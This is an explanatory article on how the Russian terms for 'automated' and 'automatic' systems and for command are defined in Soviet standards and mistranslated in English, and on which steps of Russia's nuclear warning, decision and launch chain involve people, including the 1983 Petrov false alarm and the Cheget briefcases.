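# "Automated" and "automatic" in Russian military language, and how Western accounts have misread Russian nuclear automation

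## What do "automated" and "automatic" mean in Russian technical language?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules and equipment through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and get that decision to the crews who fire them. Russia inherited most of its nuclear command and control from the Soviet Union. The official names of the main systems contain the adjective *avtomatizirovannyy*, "automated". English-language accounts often translate this as "automatic", which is a different word in Russian, *avtomaticheskiy*. The difference matters because most readers of these accounts want to know whether a person or a machine decides on a Russian nuclear launch.

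"Is it automatic?" is too coarse a question to ask about a whole command system. A launch has four stages:

- warning, in which satellites, radars and computers detect missiles and report them to the leadership;
- decision, the choice to launch or not;
- order, in which that choice travels to the forces as a command they can verify;
- launch, the firing of the missiles themselves.

Machines may do nearly everything at one stage and nothing at another. If a president orders a strike and a missile is launched a minute later by remote command, with no crew on site, the launch stage runs without people, but a person has made the decision. If instead a computer determines when to launch and a crew turns the keys on its instruction, people take part in the launch without deciding anything.

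Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them before they can decide may delegate launch authority in advance, either to junior officers or to a machine. Junior officers would decide at the time whether to launch, based on what they know. With a machine, the leaders set the launch conditions beforehand, and the device issues the order once its sensors report that those conditions are met. A machine can't panic or disobey, as officers can, but it also can't notice that its readings make no sense. A real system may combine the two, with sensors checking for an attack and officers making the final decision, and much of the dispute over Perimeter, the Soviet reserve command system, is about how it combines them.

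### The Soviet standard

The most exact account of the two words comes from civilian engineering, in *GOST 34.003-90* (1990), a Soviet state standard of terms for automated systems. Zaydenberg, Irz, Kostyukov and colleagues drew it up for the ministry in charge of the electrical and instrument-making industries. The Soviet standards committee approved it on 27 December 1990, and it took effect on 1 January 1992. Its terms are obligatory in documentation and literature that fall under standardisation work, and recommended for scientific, reference and teaching texts.

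Clause 1.1 defines an automated system as staff and a set of means for automating their work, which together implement an information technology to perform specified functions. A note lists several types, including automated control systems (ASU, from the Russian *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*) and computer-aided design systems.

The staff are a component of an automated system. Clause 2.12 has a separate term, roughly "the set of automation means", for all the components except the people. In this vocabulary, an unstaffed bunker full of computers and radio equipment is therefore only the technical part of an automated system. Clause 2.3 adds the documents that set out the rights and duties of users and operating staff. Those documents would show who may decide what, but for a nuclear command system they are secret.

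Appendix 1 defines an automated process as one that people and means of automation carry out jointly, and an automatic process as one that runs without human participation. The standard defines an automated system in clause 1.1 but has no general entry for an "automatic system", so the contrast is between processes, and a single system can include both kinds.

An automated system must, by definition, include automatic actions. Clause 1.4 defines a task of an automated system as a function, or part of one, in the form of a formalised set of automatic actions that leads to a result of a given type. Computing a missile's track from radar returns would count as a task, and so would encrypting a message. Gosstandart's *RD 50-680-88* (1988), guidance from the Soviet standards committee that took effect in 1990, states more explicitly that automated systems perform their functions, tasks and procedures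 in "automated (interactive)" or automatic modes. As the word in brackets indicates, "automated", when it describes a mode of working, means that a person and a machine interact.

*GOST 34.003-90* defines a dialogue mode (clause 4.11), in which a person steers the solution of a task by changing its conditions or the order of the system's work after evaluating the information the equipment presents. In the non-automated mode (clause 4.12), which the standard translates into English as "manual mode", only a person performs the function. A function of an automated system may therefore be performed by a machine alone, by a machine with a person steering, or by a person alone, and the system is still called "automated".

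Item 10 of the appendix defines *upravlenie*, the word translated as both "control" and "command" in the names of these systems, as a set of purposeful actions: assessing the situation and the state of the thing being controlled, choosing what to do, and doing it. The four stages of a launch fit this definition closely. Warning provides the assessment, decision is the choice, and order and launch carry it out. The definition does not specify who or what assesses the situation or makes the choice.

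The military part of the standard does not reserve any decision for a human being either. Section 9, on automated control systems for military purposes, contains only one term, stability (*ustoychivost'*), which combines survivability, immunity to interference and reliability. Clause 3.12 defines survivability as the capacity to go on performing a set volume of functions, within set limits, despite outside effects and the failure of components. Since clause 2.12 counts people among the components, a very literal reader could stretch this definition to cover a command system that keeps working after losing some of its operators, though the drafters probably did not intend that.

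### A thermostat and a control room

A household thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. No person takes part, so the process is automatic. *Teoriya upravleniya* ("Control Theory"; Agaev, Aleskerov et al., 2024), a glossary from the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, defines an automatic controller as a device that receives signals of a quantity's deviation and converts them to control the part that acts. T. K. Vintsyuk's entry on automated control systems in the Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine (*Avtomatyzovana systema keruvannya*, 2001) describes regulators that hold a parameter roughly steady as the forerunners of the automated systems that Ukrainian engineers began to build for industrial processes in the 1950s.

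Vintsyuk's examples include automated dispatch systems. In a power grid's control room, sensors across the network report voltages and flows, and computers process the readings and display them on the dispatcher's screen. In industrial control, clause 7.4 of *GOST 34.003-90* calls this an information function, which ends when the information reaches the staff or leaves the system. When the dispatcher sees a line close to its limit, she asks the computer what would happen if she took it out of service. She works in dialogue mode, changing her assumptions and asking again until she settles on a plan, and then sends the switching command. If the remote link to a substation has failed, she telephones, and an electrician throws the switch by hand in non-automated mode.

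Meanwhile, a protective relay may have cut off a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, before anyone in the room knew of the fault. This is an automatic process. Clause 7.2 provides for this kind of local automation, which performs a control function on its own.

All of this is one automated system. It would be wrong to report that the grid runs automatically, because a dispatcher decides on the plan, or that people control every switch, because the relay trips on its own. For nuclear command, the useful question is likewise whether a person makes the launch decision, as with the dispatcher's plan, or a device makes it, as with the relay's trip.

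Agaev and colleagues define automated control as control with a person in the loop who keeps certain functions. These may be the most general ones, such as setting goals or supervising, or those that resist automation. In automatic control, the controlling side and the controlled side are both technical, and there is no person in the loop. The thermostat is hard to classify under these definitions. Someone set it to 20 degrees, which looks a lot like setting a goal, so central heating could count as automated.

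Whether a system is automated or automatic depends on where the process starts. A person takes part in a thermostat's operation if the process starts when the owner turns the dial, but not if it starts on the next cold night. The difference doesn't matter for heating, but it is nearly the whole disagreement over a machine that leaders have switched on in advance, after choosing the conditions for a launch. A defender of the machine could call it automated because people chose the conditions and switched it on, while a critic could call it automatic because nobody would be judging the situation when the order went out. Both would be using the Russian definitions correctly. It is clearer to ask whether, at the time of the attack, a person has to choose before the order can go out.

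### How much the definitions can bear

The definitions of the two processes carry less authority than the clauses around them. They come from an appendix headed "for reference", which explains general engineering terms that readers need to follow the standard. Clause 1.1, which makes the staff part of the system, belongs to the obligatory text. This difference matters little for the argument about nuclear command, which relies mainly on clause 1.1.

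The 1990 vocabulary was still current three decades later. *GOST R 59792-2021*, a Russian standard on testing automated systems, takes its terms from GOST 34.003. A later terminology standard, GOST R 59853-2021, may have formally replaced the 1990 text or changed its wording, but this is unconfirmed. The contrast between the two terms has survived, since Agaev and colleagues drew it again in 2024. They checked their glossary against some 17,000 publications by the institute's staff from 2004 to 2023, and its entries made up more than 80 per cent of the scientific terms in them. That is good evidence of current usage, though mostly at one institute.

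A more serious limit is that "automated" covers a wide range of systems. V. D. Chertovskoy, a control theorist in St Petersburg, divides control into a cycle that runs from planning and measurement through the analysis of deviations to the choice among options. In his article on automatic and automated systems, *Teoriya upravleniya*, control is manual if people do every stage, automatic if computers do every stage, and automated if computers do at least one stage but not all.

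A nuclear launch system is "automated" in this sense if a computer plots the tracks of incoming missiles and a president does everything else. It is also automated if computers detect the attack, choose the response and send the order, and a crew turns the keys. The term excludes systems with no people or no machines, but it covers almost every arrangement that anyone has argued about.

Chertovskoy also sorts automated systems by how much the computer does. In an information-retrieval system, the computer plans, measures and checks results against the plan, and a person does the rest. In an advisory system, the computer works at every stage but only makes recommendations, and the manager takes the final decision in dialogue with it. In an "information-controlling" system, the computer also works at every stage, but he does not assign the final decision to anyone. He lists this class under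 automated systems, although a few lines earlier he notes that automatic systems are sometimes called "information-controlling". So a specialist trying to separate the two categories ends up with a label that applies to both, which blurs the distinction for the systems in which computers do the most.

Other writers make similar slips. Agaev and colleagues define an automated control system as one in which a person keeps some functions, yet their entry for the industrial type, the automated process control system, mentions only hardware and software. Under the 1990 standard, that describes the set of automation means and leaves out the staff. Vintsyuk also puts the machines first, defining an automated control system as a collection of automatic devices that, with human participation, keep the controlled objects working. None of these writers denies that people take part, but they differ on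 whether those people are part of the system. A translator who read only Agaev and colleagues' entry on process control could reasonably conclude that "automated" refers to equipment alone.

Vintsyuk argues that purely automatic control is impossible in principle in systems that manage people as well as technology, because people have to set the goals and make the final choice in many problems that nobody can fully formalise. His argument holds for the work of a military staff as a whole. It doesn't rule out a pre-programmed nuclear launch, even though a nuclear command system manages officers as well as missiles, because sending a prepared order once certain sensor readings agree is easy to formalise, whether or not it is wise.

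There is less direct evidence of what soldiers meant by "automated" than of what engineers meant. *Základní požadavky na automatizované systémy velení vojskům a možné zásady jejich výstavby* (Tkačenko and Fedotov, 1965) is an early article on the requirements for automated troop-command systems, written for a Czechoslovak military journal by two colonels who were apparently Soviet. It starts from the problem that new weapons and their carriers had changed the nature of combat and made command harder. Armies were responding by improving their staffs' organisation and working methods and their existing means of command, and increasingly by automating command processes with new communications equipment and electronic computers. Automation is one remedy here alongside better staff work, and the staffs remain. This agrees with the civil standard of 25 years later. The article is about commanding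 troops, however, and it would be a mistake to read it as a promise about nuclear launch.

"Automated" was also an everyday word. By Vintsyuk's count, Soviet organisations created 2,778 automated control systems between 1966 and 1975, 989 of them for managing enterprises. A television factory in Lviv put Ukraine's first enterprise system into service in 1968. Soviet readers who saw the adjective in the name of a military system had already met it many times in the names of computer systems that tracked inventory and payrolls.

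### Why English blurs the pair

Engineers who write in English can keep "automated" and "automatic" apart, but in ordinary speech the words overlap, and where they differ, English usage is often the opposite of Russian. An automatic car needs a driver, and an automatic rifle needs somebody to hold the trigger. "Automated" in everyday English tends to mean that a machine has taken over somebody's job, as with a telephone line that no human answers or a warehouse whose workers have gone, whereas in the Soviet standard it means that a person is still involved, with a machine to help.

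So even a correct translation can mislead. *Avtomatizirovannyy* is a participle, like "automated", and literally means "having undergone automation". The implication that people do part of the work comes from an engineering convention, not from the grammar, and Russian students of control theory learn it along with the names of two separate subjects. Chertovskoy treats the theory of automatic control as an established field with many textbooks, and the theory of automated control as one still at an early stage. General readers of English don't associate the two words with separate subjects.

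Vintsyuk reasonably uses the Ukrainian equivalent of "semi-automatic" for the human-machine mode of working, but the term does not resolve this ambiguity because it does not specify which act the person performs. A person in a partly mechanical sequence might confirm an alarm or authorise a launch, and only authorising the launch is a decision to go to war.

Official Russian usage, at least, has been consistent. *GOST 34.003-90* gives "automated system" as the English for the term in clause 1.1 and reserves "automatic" for the local devices in clause 7.2. The official English titles of *GOST R 59390-2021*, which fixes terms for control systems at nuclear power plants, and *GOST R 71765-2024*, on the control of industrial processes, both use "automated control systems". Translating these names with "automatic" would depart from the English equivalents that the Russian standards bodies supply.

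English may also often use neither word where Russian uses one. Multitran's *Terms containing battle command system*, a page from a user-compiled dictionary, pairs the English "army battle command system" with a Russian name that begins with *avtomatizirovannaya*. A single entry by volunteers is weak evidence of general practice, but the translator evidently felt that the Russian name needed the adjective even though the English name doesn't include it.

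## Which Russian words for command are hard to put into English?

In the names of Russian command systems, *avtomatizirovannyy* comes before two nouns, *sistema* ("system") and *upravlenie*. *Upravlenie* has no single English equivalent. Translators have used "command", "control", "management", "guidance" and "steering", and their choice affects how much a reader thinks the machine is doing.

### *Upravlenie*

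No everyday English word covers the whole cycle of assessing, choosing and acting that *GOST 34.003-90* calls *upravlenie*. "Command" suggests an officer giving orders, while "control" can describe what either an officer or a valve does. "Management" suggests budgets and schedules, and "guidance", for missiles, means steering them to a target. The standard also lists *upravlenie* alongside research and design as a field in which people use automated systems, and "management" would be the natural translation there.

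A NATO glossary of Russian, English and French military terms translates *upravlenie* in several ways in its first few pages. The word is rendered as "steering" for a submarine's rudder, "control" for its buoyancy, "internal management" within a military unit, and "command and control" for troops. These are all good translations, but someone reading only the English can't tell that the Russian word is the same each time.

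The armed forces' own usage was just as broad. The faculty of the Soviet General Staff Academy compiled the Soviet Ministry of Defense's *Dictionary of Basic Military Terms* (1965), which a Canadian government bureau later translated for a US Air Force series. The American editor warned that a number of Soviet terms have no exact English equivalent, and listed the frequent ones. The list translates *upravlenie voyskami* (the *upravlenie* of troops) as "control of troops" and "military management". It treats *rukovodstvo* separately, as "direction" when the Communist Party does it and "command" when it is strictly military. But in the dictionary's entry for *upravlenie voyskami*, the translators wrote "troop command and control", and the definition describes commanders and staffs constantly directing everything their subordinates do.

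The entry two places later is for *upravlyaemaya aviatsionnaya bomba*, a "guided aerial bomb", which can change its flight path after an aircraft drops it. *Upravlyaemaya* comes from the same verb as *upravlenie*. Russian uses this root both for a general directing an army and for a bomb correcting its course, so readers can't tell from the root alone whether a person is doing the directing.

Another English rendering is "troop control". It appears in the CIA's *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs* (1978), a cover memorandum for a secret Soviet journal's article on using network diagrams to streamline planning. In ordinary English, the phrase sounds like keeping soldiers disciplined. Here it almost certainly translates *upravlenie voyskami*, the work of planning and directing what troops do.

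Russian grammar causes another kind of error. *Upravlenie* takes its object in the instrumental case, which Russian also uses for the person *by* whom something is done. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) writes that the Central Command Post of the Strategic Rocket Forces "provides for centralized combat management by all duty forces", which makes the duty forces sound like the ones in command. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet Air Force, very probably meant command *of* all duty forces.

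"Control" is also a poor translation of the Russian word *kontrol'*, which mostly means checking. The *Glossary of Arms Control Terms* (1988), from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), a US government translation service, gives "monitoring" and "verification" for *kontrol'*. The Russian phrase for "arms control" does use *kontrol'*, but the glossary marks it as a Soviet translation of the English term. It gives "control equipment" and "firing control gear" for *upravlenie*. So English "control" can stand for either *upravlenie*, which means directing something, or *kontrol'*, which means only watching it.

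The 1965 dictionary describes an automated radio system as one whose basic processes run automatically, "without human intervention, but under human control". The Russian word behind "control" could be *upravlenie*, which would mean that a person directs the equipment, or *kontrol'*, which would mean that a person watches it and perhaps steps in when something goes wrong. The English translation doesn't show which word was used, and in a weapon system the difference would be large.

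### ASU, *boevoe upravlenie* and ASBU

The 1965 dictionary's entry on the ASU, or automated control system, for commanding troops describes technical equipment that helps to collect, process and store information and do operational calculations. Its purpose is to make commanders and staffs more effective, so people are still involved. The next entry covers the equivalent system for air defence troops. The two Russian names differ only in the kind of troops, but in the second the translators dropped "command" and kept "control", and the definition mentions only a complex of technical equipment. A reader comparing the English entries might conclude that officers command the army while machines control the air defences, which the Russian headwords don't support.

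The same translators also mistranslated *avtomatizirovannaya* ("automated") as "automatic" in the entry for a navigation system that works out a ship's or aircraft's position by itself but lets the crew steer by hand. A few entries later, they correctly used "automatic" for an *avtomaticheskaya* jamming station, which tunes itself to the enemy's wavelength without an operator. A careful reader can recover the difference because the dictionary prints each Russian headword beside its translation, but most English texts about Russian command systems don't include the Russian terms.

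The NATO glossary's entry on the ASU for troops is more recent, and its Russian and English texts do not quite match. In the Russian, the computers and special equipment are for carrying out (*realizatsiya*) the functions of command bodies. In the English, they "support" those functions, which sounds like a smaller role. The list of functions that follows fits the English better, because it includes collecting and displaying information, allocating resources by calculation, simulating operations and preparing data for decisions, but not making the decisions. The entry concerns military command in general, so it doesn't settle what a nuclear system may do.

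*Boevoe*, the "B" in ASBU, is an adjective from the word for battle. Translators often absorb it into another word, as when FBIS translates *boevaya chast'*, literally "combat part", as "warhead". In terms for command, it distinguishes fighting from routine activity. Ryabikhin describes a national defence centre in Moscow with separate control centres for nuclear forces, for combat command and for "day-to-day" activity. *Boevoe upravlenie* is the command of forces in their fighting role. In the rocket forces, judging by the tasks that officers list for their systems, this mostly means sending orders to launchers, collecting reports and monitoring readiness.

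"Combat command" is close to this. "Combat management" is a riskier translation, because Western navies use "combat management system" for the shipboard computers that combine sensor data and help a crew assign weapons to targets. A reader who knows that usage could mistake the Russian system for a computer that directs the fighting, when it has traditionally carried messages.

In the full name, *avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya*, the endings show which noun each adjective modifies. *Avtomatizirovannaya* is feminine and agrees with *sistema*, while *boevogo* agrees with *upravleniya*, so the phrase means an automated system for combat command. English adjectives have no such endings, so "automated combat control system" can also mean a system for automated combat control, which is much more alarming.

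"Automated combat command and control system" has the same weakness but is probably the best English available. The Western military pair "command and control" imperfectly translates a single Russian noun. McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, caution that many US and NATO terms don't quite suit the Russian context. For instance, Russian military publications use "military decision-making process" only for foreign armies, although the Russian army clearly has such a process. They still settled on "automated command and control" for the Russian systems. The phrase at least conveys both human authority and technical regulation.

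### The fourth-generation system

On 27 April 2011 Colonel Vadim Koval, a spokesman for the Strategic Rocket Forces (RVSN), told the news agency RIA Novosti that the force had begun introducing its fourth-generation ASBU. *RVSN's Fourth Generation ASBU Being Introduced* (2011), a blog post that translates the report, renders ASBU as "automated combat command and control system", which follows the Russian closely. Besides the traditional tasks of sending orders, gathering reports and monitoring launchers, the new system handled the exchange of plans for using the missiles and supported retargeting.

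It could also send orders straight to the launchers. Another Russian agency, quoted in the post, said that orders from a central command post had until then passed through army, division and regimental command posts. The blogger wondered how much of this was new, because the force's commander had described the third generation in similar terms in 2007.

Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011), a Polish magazine article from the same day, calls it an *automatyczny system dowodzenia*, an "automatic command system". *Dowodzenie*, "command", translates *upravlenie* well, but *automatyczny* is the wrong adjective. Polish has *zautomatyzowany* for "automated", and the article itself gives the Russian name in Polish spelling with *awtomatizirowannaja*. It later uses the same adjective to describe the system's fault-finding as fully automatic, which may well be correct.

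The magazine also describes the system as assigning new targets to missiles, whereas Koval reportedly said that it supported retargeting. Together with the word "automatic", the magazine's description suggests that a machine chooses what to destroy. Koval didn't specify who chooses the targets, but nothing he said implied that the machine does.

Two Russian news agencies translated nearly the same Defence Ministry statement 16 months apart. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces upgrade combat control systems* (2014) refers to an "automated combat control system", "mobile command posts" and "control of nuclear weapons". Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) calls these an "automatic combat management system", "mobile management points" and "nuclear weapons management". Interfax's headline omits "automatic" and could describe almost any military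 software, but the text below it suggests a system that runs by itself.

"Mobile management points", the oddest of these phrases, almost certainly translates *podvizhnye punkty upravleniya*. A *punkt upravleniya* is a command post, a place from which officers command, and the translators of the 1965 dictionary used "control point" and "control post". "Management point" doesn't suggest that anyone is there, so it hides the officers' role, just as "automatic" wrongly suggests a machine that acts by itself.

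Both agencies then reported that orders would reach the launchers without passing through intermediate links. These links are the staffed command posts that used to relay the orders. The new route bypasses the people at those posts and shortens the order stage, but it still begins with an order from a central command post and doesn't change who decides. After the word "automatic", readers could take the reports to mean that the system bypasses people entirely.

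A year later, Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016) used "automated" throughout and "control centers" instead of "management points". The earlier wording therefore looks like one translator's choice rather than a settled view of the system.

The retargeting function poses a smaller translation problem. The blog has "operational retargeting", while TASS says the system can "promptly retarget" missiles. The Russian adjective was presumably *operativnoe*, which can refer to the operational level of war but often just means quick. In the NATO glossary, *operativnyy sbor* of information is "efficient" collection in English and "immediate" collection in French. Ryabikhin credits the new system with "inflight targeting" of modern missiles, but none of the agency versions mentions changing a target in flight. He may have had other information, or "prompt"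 may have become "inflight" in translation.

He calls the system the "Combat Management Automated (computer aided) System". The name is awkward, and "management" carries the usual risk, but "computer aided" is the most useful explanation in any of these versions because it implies that the computer is helping somebody. However, he applies the same label to Kazbek, the main command system of the strategic nuclear forces, and to the rocket forces' fourth-generation system. Elsewhere in the essay he treats Kazbek as separate from the rocket forces' own command system. ASBU is a term for a kind of system, and an English reader who took it for a proper name would mistake the two systems for one.

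An English online encyclopedia article on the Cheget, the briefcase terminal of Kazbek, also uses the wrong adjective for Kazbek. It calls the Cheget part of "the automatic system for the command and control" of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, which suggests that the system can operate without the president. The article goes on to describe a linked communications network that senior officials use while deciding whether to launch, so a reader who gets that far can correct the first impression.

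### Control systems as office software

Civilian translations have sometimes erred in the opposite direction. The Soviet journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* ("Automation and Remote Control") published two articles by O. I. Aven under the heading "Automated control systems". The English abstract of the first, *On methodology and standards for management computerization* (1979), gives the topic as "MIS design", where MIS is short for management information system, but the next sentence says that existing standards often mislead "control system developers". The abstract of the second, *Outlook for Management Automation* (1985), also refers to "MIS developments". Given the heading, "MIS" very probably translates ASU in both abstracts.

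In Western business, a management information system gathers data and produces reports for managers. The term fit Soviet enterprise systems that tracked stock and payrolls reasonably well, and the 1979 article's library classification begins with 658, the number for business management. The translators apparently chose the closest term their readers already knew.

The rendering "management information system" misleads when applied to other kinds of ASU. An information system delivers reports to a manager, whereas *upravlenie* includes carrying out the manager's decisions. The ASU of a chemical plant, for example, may open valves. An ASBU transmits the orders on which crews or launchers act, and anyone who thought of it as a "combat management information system" would picture officers reading screens and miss its main purpose. The French name in the NATO glossary, *système d'information et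 de commandement*, is slightly misleading in the same way. It drops "automated" and adds "information", though it keeps "command".

The translation "automatic" implies that the machine makes the decision, though the Russian name doesn't specify who or what does. "Management information system" is too narrow because it excludes actions that the Russian name can cover. The table lists these translations and the mistakes they encourage.

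| Russian term | Literal sense | Common renderings | Error each invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *upravlenie* | directing something: assessing, choosing, acting | command; control; management; guidance | "Command": an officer must be doing it. "Control": a device is regulating something, or someone is only checking. "Management": it is office administration. "Guidance": it is only the steering of a weapon. |
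| *kontrol'* | checking | control; monitoring; verification | "Control": the person checking also directs. "Monitoring" and "verification" are usually safe. |
| *upravlenie voyskami* | directing troops | troop control; military management; troop command and control | "Troop control": it means discipline. "Military management": it means administration. "Command and control": the Russian makes the same distinctions as NATO. |
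| *punkt upravleniya* | a point from which someone directs | command post; control centre; management point | "Control centre": it is mainly a room of equipment. "Management point": nobody there commands. "Command post" is usually safe. |
| *boevoe upravlenie* | directing forces in combat | combat command and control; combat control; combat management | "Combat control": a device regulates the fighting. "Combat management": a computer runs the battle. |
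| ASU | automated system for directing something | automated control system; management information system | "Automated control system": no staff are involved. "Management information system": it only produces reports. |
| ASBU | automated system for directing forces in combat | automated combat control system; automatic combat management system; Combat Management Automated (computer aided) System | "Automated combat control": the command itself is automated. "Automatic": no person has to decide. The capitalised form: it is the name of one particular system. |

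## Which steps run without people inside an "automated" command system?

*Avtomatizirovannyy* means that people and machines share the work, but it doesn't specify how they divide it. In Russia's main command chain, which runs from early-warning satellites to missile launchers, the division changes from step to step. Machines produce the warning almost by themselves, and political and military leaders decide how to respond. A crew may or may not be involved in firing the missile, and public evidence is thinnest for this step.

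The fullest recent description of the chain is *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) by Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces. He relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. For the launch procedure, he relies mostly on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on command systems. Podvig mainly describes Soviet practice. He thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same, though parts of it may have changed.

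The table marks each step of the chain, with "joint" for work that people and machines share.

| Stage | Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detecting launches and classifying the attack | Automatic |
| Warning | Passing the alarm to higher command posts | Automatic for at least some alarms |
| Warning | Judging whether the alarm is genuine | Human, sometimes after the alarm has already gone up |
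| Decision | Making the forces able to receive a launch order | Joint: leaders choose, and their terminals transmit |
| Decision | Choosing to launch | Human |
| Order | Carrying the order to the missiles | Joint if staffed posts relay it, automatic if it goes straight to the launchers |
| Launch | Firing the missile | Joint if a crew takes part, automatic if the missile responds to a remote signal |

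### The warning

Ryabikhin lists maximum automation of warning messages among the principles behind the Soviet warning system. Designers originally planned two channels for Oko, the first Soviet early-warning satellites. An automatic channel would process the sensor data, and a visual channel would let operators evaluate the situation for themselves. The designers later eliminated the visual channel.

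The chief designers defended this by arguing that highly qualified specialists had developed the decision algorithm, which was then repeatedly checked and improved. An operator, they said, had much less training, and his performance depended partly on his emotional state.

The equipment also changes the threat level without human approval. Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples of threat levels. According to Ryabikhin, the operator reports on a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is wrong or unimportant and should go no further. Ryabikhin doesn't explain who decides whether the operator is right.

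"Automatic" is therefore the right word for part of this automated system, and Russian officials apparently use it too. The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System* quotes the Russian Defence Ministry as claiming that the early-warning system was one of the first to detect possible missile attacks "in a fully automatic mode". The ministry was describing only detection, and the phrase would be wrong for the command chain as a whole.

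Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) uses "automatic" more loosely. The system detects an attack only once it is under way, which leaves so little time that the procedures for assessment and decision-making "have to be almost automatic". Here the word seems to describe people following a drill. Under the Soviet standard, that process would not be automatic, because people would still carry it out.

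In Ryabikhin's account, people supervise a process that normally reaches its result without them. He writes that threat levels change automatically, but also that the entire process is "impossible without human involvement". The two claims are compatible because, as he describes it, operators control the running of the system and can influence the results it calculates in automatic mode, but rarely need to make a decision. The algorithms rest on models of what an enemy might do, and he concedes that their developers can't foresee every natural event, provocation or emergency.

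According to *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's project site, Russia had launched six EKS satellites, a newer series than Oko, by 2026, and four of them may have been working that January. Four are probably enough to watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Two ground centres, at Serpukhov-15 near Moscow and near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East, process the satellite data. According to The War Zone, they pass the results to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. It is unclear whether the newer system gives its operators more or less to do than Oko did.

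### Petrov's alarm

The best-known test of this arrangement came on the night of 26 September 1983, when the computer at Serpukhov-15 reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In the popular version of the story, he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to pass the alarm on.

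Podvig reconstructs the night differently. An algorithm generated the alarm, and the equipment sent it automatically to the next level up, the command centre of the early-warning army. Petrov's crew checked the hardware and software and found nothing wrong, but their visual picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the army command centre that he believed the alarm was false. The alarm seems to have travelled automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff, and his assessment went up the same chain.

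Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only the previous December, produced false alarms.

Ryabikhin's general description and Podvig's account of that night mostly agree. In both, the machine sends the warning, and the operator can dispute it but can't stop it from going out. They differ over the visual channel. Ryabikhin describes it as a plan that the designers later abandoned, but Petrov's crew evidently used it. Ryabikhin gives no date, so the designers may have removed it after 1983. Or they may have kept the picture for operators but excluded them from producing the official assessment. Neither text directly supports either explanation, and Ryabikhin may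 have compressed a longer history.

The designers' case for trusting the algorithm over the operator looks weaker after the 1983 false alarm. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* offers a more detailed but admittedly speculative explanation. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle to reduce background sunlight. That night, the sun, clouds and satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite and greatly increased the background instead. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in another orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle. The experts who wrote the algorithm hadn't anticipated this case, and a less expert officer judged it correctly using a picture and some common sense.

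An earlier false alarm supports the designers, however. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was showing the system to a senior party official, and he ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the system automatically sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Staff at the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

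If Petrov had said nothing, or had confirmed the attack, officers above him at the army command centre, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would still have had to assess the alarm. In *EKS*, an article on Russia's early-warning satellites, Hendrickx suggests that these officers could well have called it off because ground radars had not confirmed it. Podvig agrees that they would probably have recognised it as false. He found no evidence that the General Staff was considering action, and believes the most it could have done was start the procedure that prepares the forces for a launch order.

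### Kazbek and Cheget

People carry out the first steps of that procedure. After the General Staff receives and validates an alarm, its duty officer contacts the leadership over a secure network called Kavkaz, which sets up a conference call. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree on a course of action, they use their Cheget terminals, the "nuclear briefcases" of the Kazbek system.

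According to Podvig, the briefcase sends a *preliminary command*, which is not a launch order. Western popular accounts usually describe the briefcase as launching the missiles. In peacetime, Podvig writes, the combat systems physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command puts them in working order and opens the channels through which a launch order could pass. Because it doesn't start a war, leaders might issue it on fairly uncertain evidence.

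Ryabikhin says the briefcases send the rocket forces' command posts a special code that permits the use of nuclear weapons. This is probably much the same step under another name. Podvig notes that his term covers both a permission and a direct command, which Yarynich's book keeps separate. Ryabikhin's "permission" looks like the first of these.

Ryabikhin also writes that there are three briefcases, and that the permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two. Podvig writes that there is no reliable information about exactly who must take part in the call, though he is almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone. So the two agree that the system required more than one person, at least in Soviet times, but only Ryabikhin gives the two-out-of-three rule.

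After the preliminary command, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from sensors detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could then decide whether to issue a launch order, and Podvig thinks that they might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single explosion. The procedure thus required two decisions from them, one before the first explosion and one after it. The first decision also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to act if the leaders died, and this part of the procedure involved Perimeter.

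Soviet planners built in this delay because they chose in the 1970s to absorb a strike before retaliating. They were confident that many of their missiles would survive an American attack, and Soviet geography kept their radars from detecting incoming missiles early enough for a considered response. In the 1980s they began moving towards launching during an attack, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions.

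Some of the automation in this part of the chain exists to prevent a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a period when the equipment was deteriorating. The central system periodically entered a neutral state, which officers called a "loss of regime", and could not send commands. In a few incidents, individual silos or regiments reported to the centre that they were in "combat mode", but the main system could prevent an accidental launch. Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening. If the description is accurate, the automation could block a launch even when units wrongly reported that they were ready to fire.

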